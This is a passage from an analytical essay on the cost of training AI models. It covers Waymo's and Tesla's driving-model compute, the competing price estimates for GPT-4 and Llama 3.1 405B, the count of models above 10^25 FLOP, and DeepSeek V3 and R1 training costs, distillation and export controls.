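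The driving data cost far more. At an assumed $40 an hour, the drivers' wages alone would come to about $18 million, four times the rent for GPT-3's run. The cars and their sensors would add to that. Unlike OpenAI, which could use existing text, Waymo had to send people out to produce its data.

Waymo's total computing bill is certainly much larger than the study's. Its cars also need models that interpret camera, lidar and radar data, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions tens of billions of miles driven in simulation. Waymo has not published the compute behind the system in its cars, so outsiders can't compare its largest training run with GPT-3's.

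### More compute makes better drivers

Baniodeh and colleagues found that the models' prediction error fell steadily as compute rose. With ten times the compute, the best model had about 4.3 times as many parameters and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. The researchers suggest this is because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a great deal of data to learn the rare cases, and because driving probably requires less stored knowledge than language does.

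A model that predicts recorded traffic well may still drive badly, because its own small mistakes lead it into situations that the recordings don't contain. Several earlier studies had found a poor match between prediction accuracy and driving performance. The Waymo team therefore had each model drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time, among recorded road users and simulated ones that could react to it. A drive counted as a failure if the model caused a collision or travelled much more or less distance than the human driver had. The number of failures also fell as compute rose. These results may have been more consistent than those of the earlier studies because the Waymo team changed little besides scale, while the earlier studies compared models of different designs.

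This is a reason to expect spending on driving compute to grow, but the study gives no basis for predicting how much a run a thousand times larger would gain. The improvement was already flattening at the top of the range. The researchers could not tell whether their models were approaching the limit of how well traffic can be predicted or were held back by limited data and simplified inputs.

Other companies had explored even less of the range. According to Baniodeh and colleagues, computational constraints limited a Cruise team's search for the best balance of model size and data to 3 × 10^17 FLOP. GM was spending more than $1 billion a year on Cruise at about that time, so the programme's size is a poor guide to how much compute its researchers could use for such a study.

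### The computer in the car

A driving model has to react within a fraction of a second, even where there is no mobile signal, so it must run on a computer in the car. In Waymo's simulations, the model produced a new action every tenth of a second. A language model can run in a data centre and take a few seconds to respond.

A model of GPT-3's size would struggle to keep up. Just to read the 673 scene tokens ten times a second, it would need

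2 × (1.75 × 10^11) × 673 × 10 ≈ 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second

The factor is 2 instead of 6 because the car only runs the model, without training it. The computation would require six H100s at 40% utilization. Their combined rated power is about 4 kilowatts, more than a car's air conditioning typically uses. The company would have to buy this hardware for every car, and in a private car it would sit idle most of the day. GPT-3 has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the largest model in Waymo's study.

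Waymo reports the same difficulty with its vision-language models, which process both images and text. They can interpret a police officer's hand signals at a crash site, but they are too slow to control the car, so Waymo uses them to give hints to a faster system that steers and brakes.

A company can still use a large training budget. It can train a large "teacher" model in a data centre, then train a small "student" model to give the same answers, and install only the student in the car. It can also train a small model on far more data than would be optimal if only training compute mattered. That makes training more expensive but reduces the computation needed in every car. The size of the deployed model is therefore a poor guide to what training cost, and a company could in principle spend as much on training as a language-model laboratory while running only a small model in its cars.

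### Tesla's clusters and Dojo

Tesla comes closest to doing this. It sells cars with a driver-assistance system, collects video from them and trains its models to drive mainly from camera images. It reported $1 billion of capital spending on AI infrastructure in the first quarter of 2024. That spring, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said Tesla would spend around $10 billion on AI computing that year, including the computers it put in its cars.

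The $1 billion is the price of buying the hardware, so it isn't comparable with the rent for GPT-3's run. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues use, hardware bought for $1 billion loses about $320 million of its value in the first year, so a run that occupied all of it for a month would use up about $27 million. Tesla does not disclose how long its runs last or how many chips they use, but a run anywhere near that size would have cost several times as much as GPT-3's.

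Tesla also tried to build its own training computer, Dojo, with chips designed for processing video. In July 2023 Musk said Tesla would spend more than $1 billion on Dojo by the end of 2024. Tesla disbanded the Dojo team in August 2025, by which time it relied mostly on Nvidia's chips for training, but Musk said in January 2026 that work on a third version would resume. Some of a compute budget can go on attempts like this to make compute cheaper, which may not succeed.

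### Who could repeat a driving system

Almost any university could afford the computing in Waymo's scaling study but could not easily get the data. Another group's study used 30,000 hours of driving. Wayve trained GAIA-1, a model that generates video of driving scenes, on 4,700 hours, about 1% of what Waymo used.

Watching other people drive could make up some of the difference. When Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the road users around Waymo's cars, every ten miles of observed driving were worth two to three miles driven by Waymo's own staff. But the cars recorded that driving with expensive sensors, so the study does not show that footage from cheap cameras would work as well.

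A company that has trained a good model must then show that it is safe, which more compute cannot do on its own. American roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If a robotaxi fleet were exactly as dangerous, the chance of its driving m miles without a death would be e^(−rm), where r is the death rate per mile. That chance falls to 5% at

m = 3 ÷ (1.2 × 10^−8) = 250 million miles

Even a fleet with a perfect record would have to drive about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it was less deadly than the average driver. Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026. Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. Waymo claims 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over its first 127 million miles, although the analysis is its own and depends on choosing a fair group of human drivers for comparison.

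Waymo argues that no amount of simulation or supervised driving can replace miles without a human in the car. It has an interest in saying so, since it has more of these miles than its rivals. But even if Waymo were wrong about how its software learns, the statistical problem would remain, because a simulator can only test for dangers that it reproduces correctly.

Permits can matter more than data or money. In October 2023 one of Cruise's cars hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company stopped its services across the country. It still had its cars, its engineers and a rich parent company, GM. Fourteen months later, GM gave up on robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business.

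Repeating only part of the task is much cheaper, as it was for StarCraft. comma.ai, a small American company that raised $3.1 million in 2016, sells a device that can steer, accelerate and brake many ordinary cars. Anyone can study and change its open-source driving software, openpilot. But the driver has to keep watching the road and take over when the system makes a mistake, which provides the reliability that Waymo has spent billions trying to build into the car. Waymo calls gradual improvement from driver assistance to full autonomy "a false summit", while Tesla has bet heavily that it will work.

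### What the billions say about conviction

Alphabet has funded self-driving cars for 17 years without making the business profitable, so it is hard to attribute Google's slower start on large language models to a general reluctance to spend on uncertain AI projects. The comparison supports Branwen to that extent.

It supports his argument less well if the argument is about investors in general. Most of the money for Waymo's largest round reportedly came from its parent, and GM, which had less to spare, stopped after eight years. The backers of robotaxis also had an unusually clear idea of what they would be selling, because people already pay for taxi rides and drivers are a large part of the cost. In 2020 nobody could say with the same confidence who would pay for a larger language model, or what they would use it for, so a company could reasonably spend billions on robotaxis and hesitate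 over a much smaller sum for a successor to GPT-3.

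## GPT-4: one training run with several prices

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Published figures for its cost include $40 million, more than $100 million, $500 million and $800 million. These prices all refer to the same model and roughly the same cluster of chips, yet the highest is twenty times the lowest. Most of the gap comes from whether the price includes the value the chips still had when training ended.

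### What outsiders know about the run

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, hardware or training compute. Fortune (2024) cites reports of 1 trillion to 1.8 trillion parameters. The usual figures for the run, about 25,000 A100s running for about 90 days, come from leaks and outside analysis, mainly by SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute, which it labels low-precision, is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 243,000 petaflop/s-days. That is 67 times as much as GPT-3 used.

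The chips, the days and the compute fit together if the chips ran at a plausible utilization:

25,000 × 90 × 86,400 seconds × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.35 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

But this does not confirm the compute independently, because Epoch AI calculated it from the hardware and the length of the run.

The amount of training text is a better test. SemiAnalysis reported 13 trillion tokens, including repeated text. A model that used a trillion parameters for every token would have needed 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the cluster could have performed in 90 days even at peak speed. If the reports are all correct, GPT-4 must use only around 270 billion of its parameters for each token.

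### The owner's price: $40 million

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to buy, which is $32,000 for each of 25,000 chips, including servers and network. They assume that buyers received a new GPU 90 days after it went on sale, or August 2020 for the A100. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so a 90-day run would have started in May, when the chips were about 1.75 years old:

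$32,000 × 10^(−0.14 × 1.75) ≈ $18,200

The run took 54 million chip-hours, or about 6,160 chip-years. At a yearly depreciation of 32%, it used up

$18,200 × 6,160 × 0.32 ≈ $36 million

Electricity adds about $3 million, assuming 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, 0.8 kilowatts of rated power per chip, 75% average draw and 10% overhead. The total of $39 million is close to the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues report.

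The run therefore used up less than 5% of the hardware's purchase price. According to the formula, the cluster had already lost about $345 million in value before training started, and none of that loss counts towards GPT-4's cost.

That earlier loss may be too high. The study's price list shows the A100 falling 17%, from $15,000 in 2020 to $12,500 in 2022, while the formula assumes a 43% drop. At the 2022 price, with the same additions for servers and network, each chip would have been worth about $25,500 and the run would have cost about $53 million. The price list has few entries, and the two prices may come from different kinds of sale, but the difference shows how much the result depends on the assumed rate of depreciation.

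### The tenant's price: $60 million to $135 million

*Report on Frontier Model Training* puts the rental cost of GPT-4's final training run at about $60 million. It cites estimates of $63 million from SemiAnalysis and $40 million from Epoch AI, and gives more weight to the first. Cottier and colleagues later published an amortized cost that is also $40 million, which is easy to confuse with Epoch AI's rental figure.

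A rent of $63 million works out to $1.17 per A100-hour. At $2.50 an hour, the rate implied by Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, the run would have cost $135 million. Doubling the amortized cost, in line with Cottier and colleagues' average, gives $80 million.

The cheapest rates also require long commitments. *Report on Frontier Model Training* points out that a contract of several years covers most of the hardware's useful life, so it resembles a mortgage more than a rental. At $1.17 per chip-hour, renting GPT-4's 25,000 chips for three years would cost about $770 million, almost as much as buying the cluster. A company with only $60 million could not have signed such a contract, even though it could have paid for the three months it needed.

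### "More than" $100 million

The only price from OpenAI itself comes from its chief executive, Sam Altman, who said GPT-4 cost "more than" $100 million to train, according to Fortune. He did not specify what the figure included.

One natural way to price GPT-4 is by the cost of developing it. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the amortized cost of the hardware for all of its development, including experiments, was $90 million. Hardware usually makes up 47% to 64% of development cost, so the total would be $140 million to $190 million. Most of the rest was for staff. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 284 contributors, about eleven times as many as its paper on GPT-3.

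Altman may equally have meant what OpenAI paid for computing alone, since the run would have cost over $100 million at some cloud prices. His remark is evidence against using $40 million as the whole cost of GPT-4, but it doesn't show which of the higher figures is best, since it doesn't rule out $500 million or $800 million.

### The buyer's price: $500 million or $800 million

*Report on Frontier Model Training* estimates that GPT-4 cost about half a billion dollars. It defines cost as the money a company must spend to create a frontier model, including buying all the hardware and covering staff, power and other running costs while the model is designed and trained.

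The estimate rests mainly on what AI companies were spending and raising. According to a leak, OpenAI expected to spend $505 million in 2022, with $416 million going to computing and data and $89 million to staff. Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees, had reportedly told investors that a model trained with about as much compute as GPT-4 would cost $1 billion. The start-up Inflection AI had raised about $1.5 billion and had probably spent much of it on a supercomputer.

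As a check, the analysis prices the hardware directly. At $15,000 each, 25,000 A100s cost $375 million. If GPUs account for 70% of a cluster's price, the whole cluster costs about $535 million.

The two calculations agree less well than they seem to. OpenAI's 2022 budget covered other models as well as GPT-4, and OpenAI rented its computing from Microsoft rather than buying a cluster. The analysis also assigns 80% of a frontier model's cost to hardware, so if the cluster alone cost $535 million, the total should be closer to $670 million.

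Cottier and colleagues use the same number of chips at the same price but reach $800 million because they add more for servers and networking. GPUs account for only 49% of their cluster's price, instead of 70%. They consider their purchase estimates for GPUs accurate to within a factor of two, so half a billion dollars falls within their range.

One reader objected that the half-billion-dollar figure includes the value of work the chips could still do for years after GPT-4. If OpenAI bought the GPUs for $375 million and used them for six months of experiments, three months for the final run and nine months of serving customers, GPT-4's development would account for half of the price, or $188 million. The author was still unsure which method to use, but replied that it depends on the question, and that the purchase price shows how much capital a newcomer needs and how much a company is betting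 on AI. Resale values were also hard to predict, because they would depend on how profitable AI models proved to be.

Another reader, who had managed large cloud budgets, thought the real cost would always be well above simple depreciation. An owner can't sell a cluster the day after training ends, and it takes time to find enough customers to keep every chip busy. An amortized cost of $40 million assumes the owner has solved both problems.

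### Which price applies to whom

| Price | What it covers | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Hardware value used up in the final run, plus electricity | An owner who will keep using the chips |
| $60–135 million | Rent for the final run | A tenant who can get a cluster for three months |
| $140–190 million | Amortized hardware for the whole project, plus electricity and staff | An owner developing a new model |
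| About $500 million | Buying the cluster, plus staff and running costs | A newcomer raising money for the whole project |
| $800 million | Buying the cluster, with higher server and network costs | A newcomer that has to buy |

$40 million is a reasonable estimate of what one more run of this size would have cost Google, which already had large clusters and plenty of other work for them. Google could therefore easily have afforded GPT-4. A start-up with no chips would have needed at least ten times as much money before it could begin. OpenAI avoided buying chips by using Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft could spread their cost over later models and other customers.

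Anthropic's figures differ in the same way. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI estimates its compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than GPT-4's. That would take 25 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilization and cost about $50 million at $2 an hour, so Amodei's figure is plausible for a final run. The $1 billion that Anthropic had reportedly mentioned to investors is about twenty times that $50 million estimate, presumably because a young company also had to pay for staff, experiments and years of access to chips.

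Repeating GPT-4's run has become cheaper since 2022. On H100s at 40% utilization, the same number of operations would take about 14.6 million chip-hours, or two months on 10,000 chips. At late-2026 rents of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that would cost $29 million to $44 million.

### Llama 3.1 405B: a cost that outsiders can check

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, is much easier to price because Meta published both its size and the amount of training text. With 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and about 15.6 trillion tokens, the counting rule gives

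6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This figure also comes from Epoch AI, and it is 80% more compute than GPT-4 took. Meta trained the model on H100s. At 40% utilization, the run would have needed about 26 million chip-hours, which would cost $53 million to $79 million at late-2026 rental prices.

Meta's cost was lower because it owned its chips. *Report on Frontier Model Training* estimates the price of an H100 at $24,000, and the usual additions for the server and network bring that to about $48,000. If the chips were a year old when training began, the amortization formula gives $34 million, and electricity adds about $2 million. Meta thus paid about as much as the amortized cost of GPT-4 for a run nearly twice as large. Buying the roughly 12,000 H100s needed to finish in 90 days would have cost almost $600 million.

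Meta let others download the model, so an organisation that wanted a model of this scale no longer had to train one. The model takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so running it takes two servers with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs each. One server is enough if each parameter is stored in one byte.

### Who else reached this scale

Epoch AI tracks models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, which is a little under half of GPT-4's compute. The table shows the first such model from each of eight developers.

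| Developer | Model | Announced | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Inflection AI | Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Zhipu AI, China | GLM-4 | January 2024 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Mistral, France | Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
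| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| xAI | Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 |

OpenAI's lead was longer than these dates suggest, because it finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it. Google announced Gemini Ultra 16 months after the training ended.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counted over 30 models above the line in June 2025, after an average of about two new ones a month in 2024. The list has 33 models from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of them. The four developers not in the table are ByteDance and Huawei in China, the chip maker Nvidia, and Aramco, the Saudi oil company.

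About ten companies and partnerships had trained models in GPT-3's class 28 months after OpenAI announced it. In about the same time after GPT-4, eleven other developers had trained models above Epoch AI's compute threshold, although GPT-4 had taken 67 times as much compute as GPT-3. The higher price changed who followed but did not reduce their number. Epoch AI's list includes no university and no publicly funded project like BLOOM.

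This partly supports the view that rivals to GPT-3 had lacked conviction. Inflection AI, Mistral and xAI did not exist in 2020, yet each reached this scale within 17 months of GPT-4's release, once investors were willing to put large sums into language models. OpenAI raised $10 billion in 2023, compared with $1 billion in 2019. But the new companies needed investors' money to buy chips, as well as conviction.

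### How firm the count is

Only nine of the 33 models have a compute estimate that Epoch AI labels high-precision, and one of those, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training. Eight models have no compute estimate, and Epoch AI includes them because of their performance and their developers' resources. Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large's compute from its known training cost and a cloud company's prices.

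Epoch AI estimated the compute of many other models from their test scores, using curves fitted to models with known compute. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, an efficient Chinese model, was 4.6 times too high. The method can therefore overestimate how much compute an efficient developer used, and some models on the list may not have crossed the threshold. The list may also omit some that did, because Epoch AI found 22 models that it thought were probably below the threshold but could not rule out.

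The line matters legally because the European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose a systemic risk. The experts drafting the safety chapter of its code of practice assumed that the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to *AI Act Documents*. The twelve developers on Epoch AI's list fit that assumption, but the number was likely to grow. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to cross the line in the coming months. If the 2024 pace of two models a month had continued after June 2025, the total would have passed 60 by October 2026.

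By then GPT-4's scale was far below the frontier. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 22 times as much as GPT-4, and was the first known model above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with alternative scenarios ranging from 10 to 80.

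## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: what a six-million-dollar run leaves out

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its language model V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, in January 2025. V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. That is a credible estimate of the rent for one successful training run, but DeepSeek had probably spent at least a hundred times as much on hardware. Many people took the figure to be the cost of competing with OpenAI. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17%, according to a CNBC report cited in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

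### Where the $5.576 million comes from

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the chip-hours for each stage and calculates their cost by assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from 14.8 trillion tokens of text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
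| Learning to handle longer passages | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the counting rule gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing the first stage's total operations by its 2.664 million chip-hours gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip. An H800 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second in the usual 16-bit number format, so utilization was 34%. DeepSeek did most of the multiplications in an 8-bit format that doubles the peak, so utilization was 17% when measured against the 8-bit peak.

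DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other, though some people doubted them. Anyone can download V3 and check its size. If the run had taken five times as many chip-hours, utilization would have been an implausible 7%, unless DeepSeek had also understated the amount of training text. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general scaling formulas and gets similar figures of 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million is much lower than DeepSeek's, mainly because it assumes that a chip rents for less than $1.20 an hour.

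### Better chips and fewer operations

V3 took about ten times as much compute as GPT-3 but cost only slightly more than Li's $4.6 million estimate. Most of that improvement came from the chips. Each H800 did about twelve times as many operations per hour as Li had assumed for a V100, at a rent one-third higher, so a dollar bought about nine times as much computation. After allowing for the rent, a factor of six comes from the H800's higher peak speed and the remaining factor of 1.5 from higher utilization. The utilization gain may not be real, because Li only assumed GPT-3's speed. If OpenAI's V100s ran at 33% utilization, the newer chips account for nearly all of the difference.

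DeepSeek's methods matter more when V3 is compared with other models from 2024. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million chip-hours with the 30.84 million H100-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. Meta's run took about eleven times as many hours and, by the counting rule, nearly twelve times as many operations, so the chips in both runs worked at almost the same speed, about 340 trillion operations a second. DeepSeek saved money because its model needed fewer operations. The two companies used similar amounts of text, and most of the saving came from using 37 billion parameters per token instead of 405 billion.

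A network that uses only some of its experts for each token is harder to train. If the router keeps choosing the same experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. DeepSeek gave each expert a bonus that affects how often the router picks it. After each training step, the software lowered the bonus for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

The experts are also spread across different chips, so the chips have to exchange data constantly. DeepSeek's chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing, so the engineers had each chip compute one batch while exchanging data for another. The 8-bit format helped too, because shorter numbers take up less memory and are quicker to send. These measures are probably why V3 reached the same speed as Meta's simpler model. Without them, much of the saving from the experts would have been lost.

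### What the price excludes

DeepSeek says that the $5.576 million covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on "architectures, algorithms, or data". The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of collecting the training text.

The official cost excludes experiments such as DeepSeek's test of the 8-bit format before adopting it. DeepSeek trained two smaller models in that format on about a trillion tokens each and compared them with versions trained in the 16-bit format. The prediction errors differed by less than 0.25%. The larger model was similar to DeepSeek-V2, which uses about 21 billion parameters per token, so each version took roughly 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. At V3's speed and price, training both versions of the larger model to test this one design choice would have cost about $400,000, or 7% of the official cost of the V3 run.

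Fine-tuning also takes work that the official run's hours leave out. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an American open model, reports a test of four learning rates for one fine-tuning stage, each using 256 chips for 36 hours. That is about 37,000 chip-hours, seven times what DeepSeek lists for all of V3's fine-tuning. The paper gives the time training took rather than a single price, partly because the main run's hours don't include such work.

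If DeepSeek's experiments used compute in the range that Cottier and colleagues use for other developers, relative to the final training run, the compute for V3's whole development would have cost between $7 million and $22 million. DeepSeek may have needed fewer experiments than those developers because it could draw on designs it had tested for V2.

### What DeepSeek owned

DeepSeek ran its own data centers, so the $2 rent is an assumed price. Buying 2,048 chips would have cost about $98 million at the $48,000 per chip estimated earlier for an H100 with its share of the server and network. If the chips were a year and a half old when training began, the run used up about $3 million of their value.

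Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* (SemiAnalysis) that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, many more than it used for the six-million-dollar run. These included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They put the total cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million, and were confident that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on GPUs.

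These estimates are much less certain than V3's chip-hours. The freely available part of the analysis includes no purchase records, and it mixes chips DeepSeek could use with chips still on order. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created DeepSeek, shared the hardware and used some of it for trading. The $1.6 billion is therefore a rough acquisition cost for two companies' equipment.

DeepSeek had said plainly what its $6 million figure covered. Patel and colleagues call the figure "wrong" and compare it to quoting the price of one part as the cost of a whole product, but their own estimates are compatible with it. V3's training run used about 4% of the 50,000 chips they estimate DeepSeek had access to, for less than two months. With 20,000 H800s and H100s available all year, DeepSeek could have done about 60 runs of that size. Once DeepSeek had published its method, another company could probably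 have copied V3 for a few million dollars in chip rental, but developing it required many more chips.

High-Flyer's history supports the argument that conviction mattered. It bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before export restrictions and two years before DeepSeek became a separate company. It funded DeepSeek with its own money because few outside investors were interested in an AI company without a business model. As a hedge fund, High-Flyer had plenty of money, but many larger companies could have bought the same chips in 2021.

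### R1: $294,000 on top of V3

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI announced the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, and R1 matched many of o1's results four months later.

DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, directly from V3's base model by reinforcement learning, so the model learned from rewards instead of worked solutions by humans. It wrote several answers to each question with a known solution, and a program checked the final results. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Guo, Yang and colleagues report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025) that R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

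R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1 itself, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on selected answers. The finished model scored 79.8% in the same competition, against 79.2% for o1. OpenAI's model was ahead on some other tests, including one of factual knowledge, where it scored 47.0% to R1's 30.1%.

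The supplement to the *Nature* paper and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), another version of the paper, contain the same cost breakdown. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, or 101,000 chip-hours. Training R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips, or 41,000 chip-hours, and creating training examples took another 5,000. At $2 per chip-hour, the total of 147,000 chip-hours comes to $294,000.

R1's $294,000 training run cost about 5% as much as V3's, but it started from the trained V3 model. The official runs for both models cost $5.87 million in total. The $294,000 also leaves out the preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on A100s with a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model.

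When R1 appeared, DeepSeek had not disclosed its compute. Patel and colleagues thought the company withheld the number because it would reveal how many chips it had. The later figure of 512 chips makes that explanation less convincing for the official runs, but it does not show how much compute DeepSeek used to find a method that worked.

### Small repetitions of the method

Other groups tried the method almost at once. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* cites a project at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, whose researchers had reported by early February 2025 that reinforcement learning with only 8,000 examples produced reasoning in a model with 7 billion parameters. By then, Hugging Face had also started Open R1, a public attempt to rebuild the whole process. DeepSeek had released R1's parameters and some data samples, but anyone repeating the training had to assemble most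 of the data and software themselves.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems can reproduce R1's central result, that rewarding correct final answers is enough to improve reasoning. But the resulting model is not equivalent to R1, which answers questions on many subjects and draws on what V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Small teams could afford such experiments because they started from a model that someone else had already trained.

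M1, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, is a better guide to the price of doing this at full scale. It has 456 billion parameters, of which 46 billion are active. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that its reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s, or about 258,000 chip-hours, and puts the cost at $0.53 million. That is nearly twice DeepSeek's total for R1, but small compared with the cost of a base model. Before the reinforcement learning, MiniMax had to train its own base model and then train it further on 7.5 trillion tokens. By the counting rule, the further training alone took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly two-thirds of V3's compute.

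### Distillation

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In its simplest form, the student learns to predict the text of the teacher's answers. It can learn more from each token if it is also trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to alternative tokens, but outsiders usually cannot get these from a commercial model.

DeepSeek used about 800,000 selected examples, most of them reasoning answers produced with an earlier stage of R1, to fine-tune six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families of Alibaba and Meta. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all, and each student went through them two or three times. For the 32-billion-parameter model, three passes take

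6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4.3 × 10^9) × 3 ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP

At V3's speed, that is about 2,000 chip-hours, or $4,000. The student models became strong at reasoning, and Guo and colleagues report that these models outperformed the standard versions of the same models. The price is so low because others had already paid to train the teacher and pretrain the students.

DeepSeek also distilled reasoning from an R1-series model into the finished V3. R1 itself starts from V3's base model, the version that existed before fine-tuning. V3's price includes only 5,000 chip-hours for that fine-tuning, which cannot cover the cost of developing the R1-series model.

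A more serious dispute is whether DeepSeek also trained on output from its American rivals' models. Patel and colleagues thought part of its data seemed to come from OpenAI's models. Republic World's *US-China AI Race Heats Up As DeepSeek’s V4 Lands With Huawei Chips* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have accused DeepSeek of unfairly building its technology off their own. DeepSeek says that it trained V4, its 2026 model, on public and licensed text and that it complies strictly with intellectual property law. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* notes that V4's technical report does not confirm the suspicion, though the report probably wouldn't do so even if the suspicion were true.

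If the accusation is right, V3's reported compute cost is still correct, but OpenAI paid for part of what made V3 capable. A developer that depends on a rival's answers also has to wait until the rival has a better model, so distillation helps it match that rival later much more than it helps it keep pace.

### How export controls shaped the hardware

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the H800, which has the H100's computing speed but a slower connection to other chips. A year later the government restricted the H800 as well, and Nvidia designed the H20, the only one of these chips still available to Chinese developers when Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2025. DeepSeek's cluster therefore depended partly on timing, because the company had bought A100s before the first restrictions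 and used H800s that became unavailable after the second.

The slower connections explain some of V3's design. Each server holds eight H800s, and chips within a server exchange data about three times as fast as chips in different servers. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers and set aside 20 of each chip's processing units for communication. An American developer with H100s had less reason to spend engineers' time on such workarounds.

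*Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that export controls cannot completely stop a country from developing near-frontier models. They can still make this harder. That is a more careful conclusion than the claim that the controls failed, for which V3 is sometimes cited as proof. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the company's problem and that the bans on advanced chips were. The argument over conviction and money misses this third obstacle, since a company like DeepSeek may be willing and able to pay for chips that nobody is allowed to sell to it.

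Chinese chips had only partly filled the gap by 2026. Huawei announced in April that its Ascend chips were compatible with V4, but running a finished model is easier than training one. In June a team led by Huawei claimed to have further trained the largest V4 model, after its main run, on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, James (2026) reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The claim came from the Shenzhen government. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training. Liang told investors that he wanted to train on more domestic chips and expected Huawei to deliver some as early as the last quarter of 2026, according to two unnamed people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

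### How fast matching later gets cheaper

V3 arrived 21 months after GPT-4 and took less than a sixth of its compute. Since V3 was clearly the better model, the compute needed to match GPT-4 must have fallen by at least a factor of 2.9 a year. But V3 also took less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, released only five months earlier, which implies a fall by a factor of more than 300 a year. Neither number is a good estimate of *algorithmic progress*, the improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given performance. The first leaves out how much better V3 was than GPT-4. The second relies on a comparison with a model that used a lot of compute for its performance, because Meta chose not to use a mixture-of-experts design.

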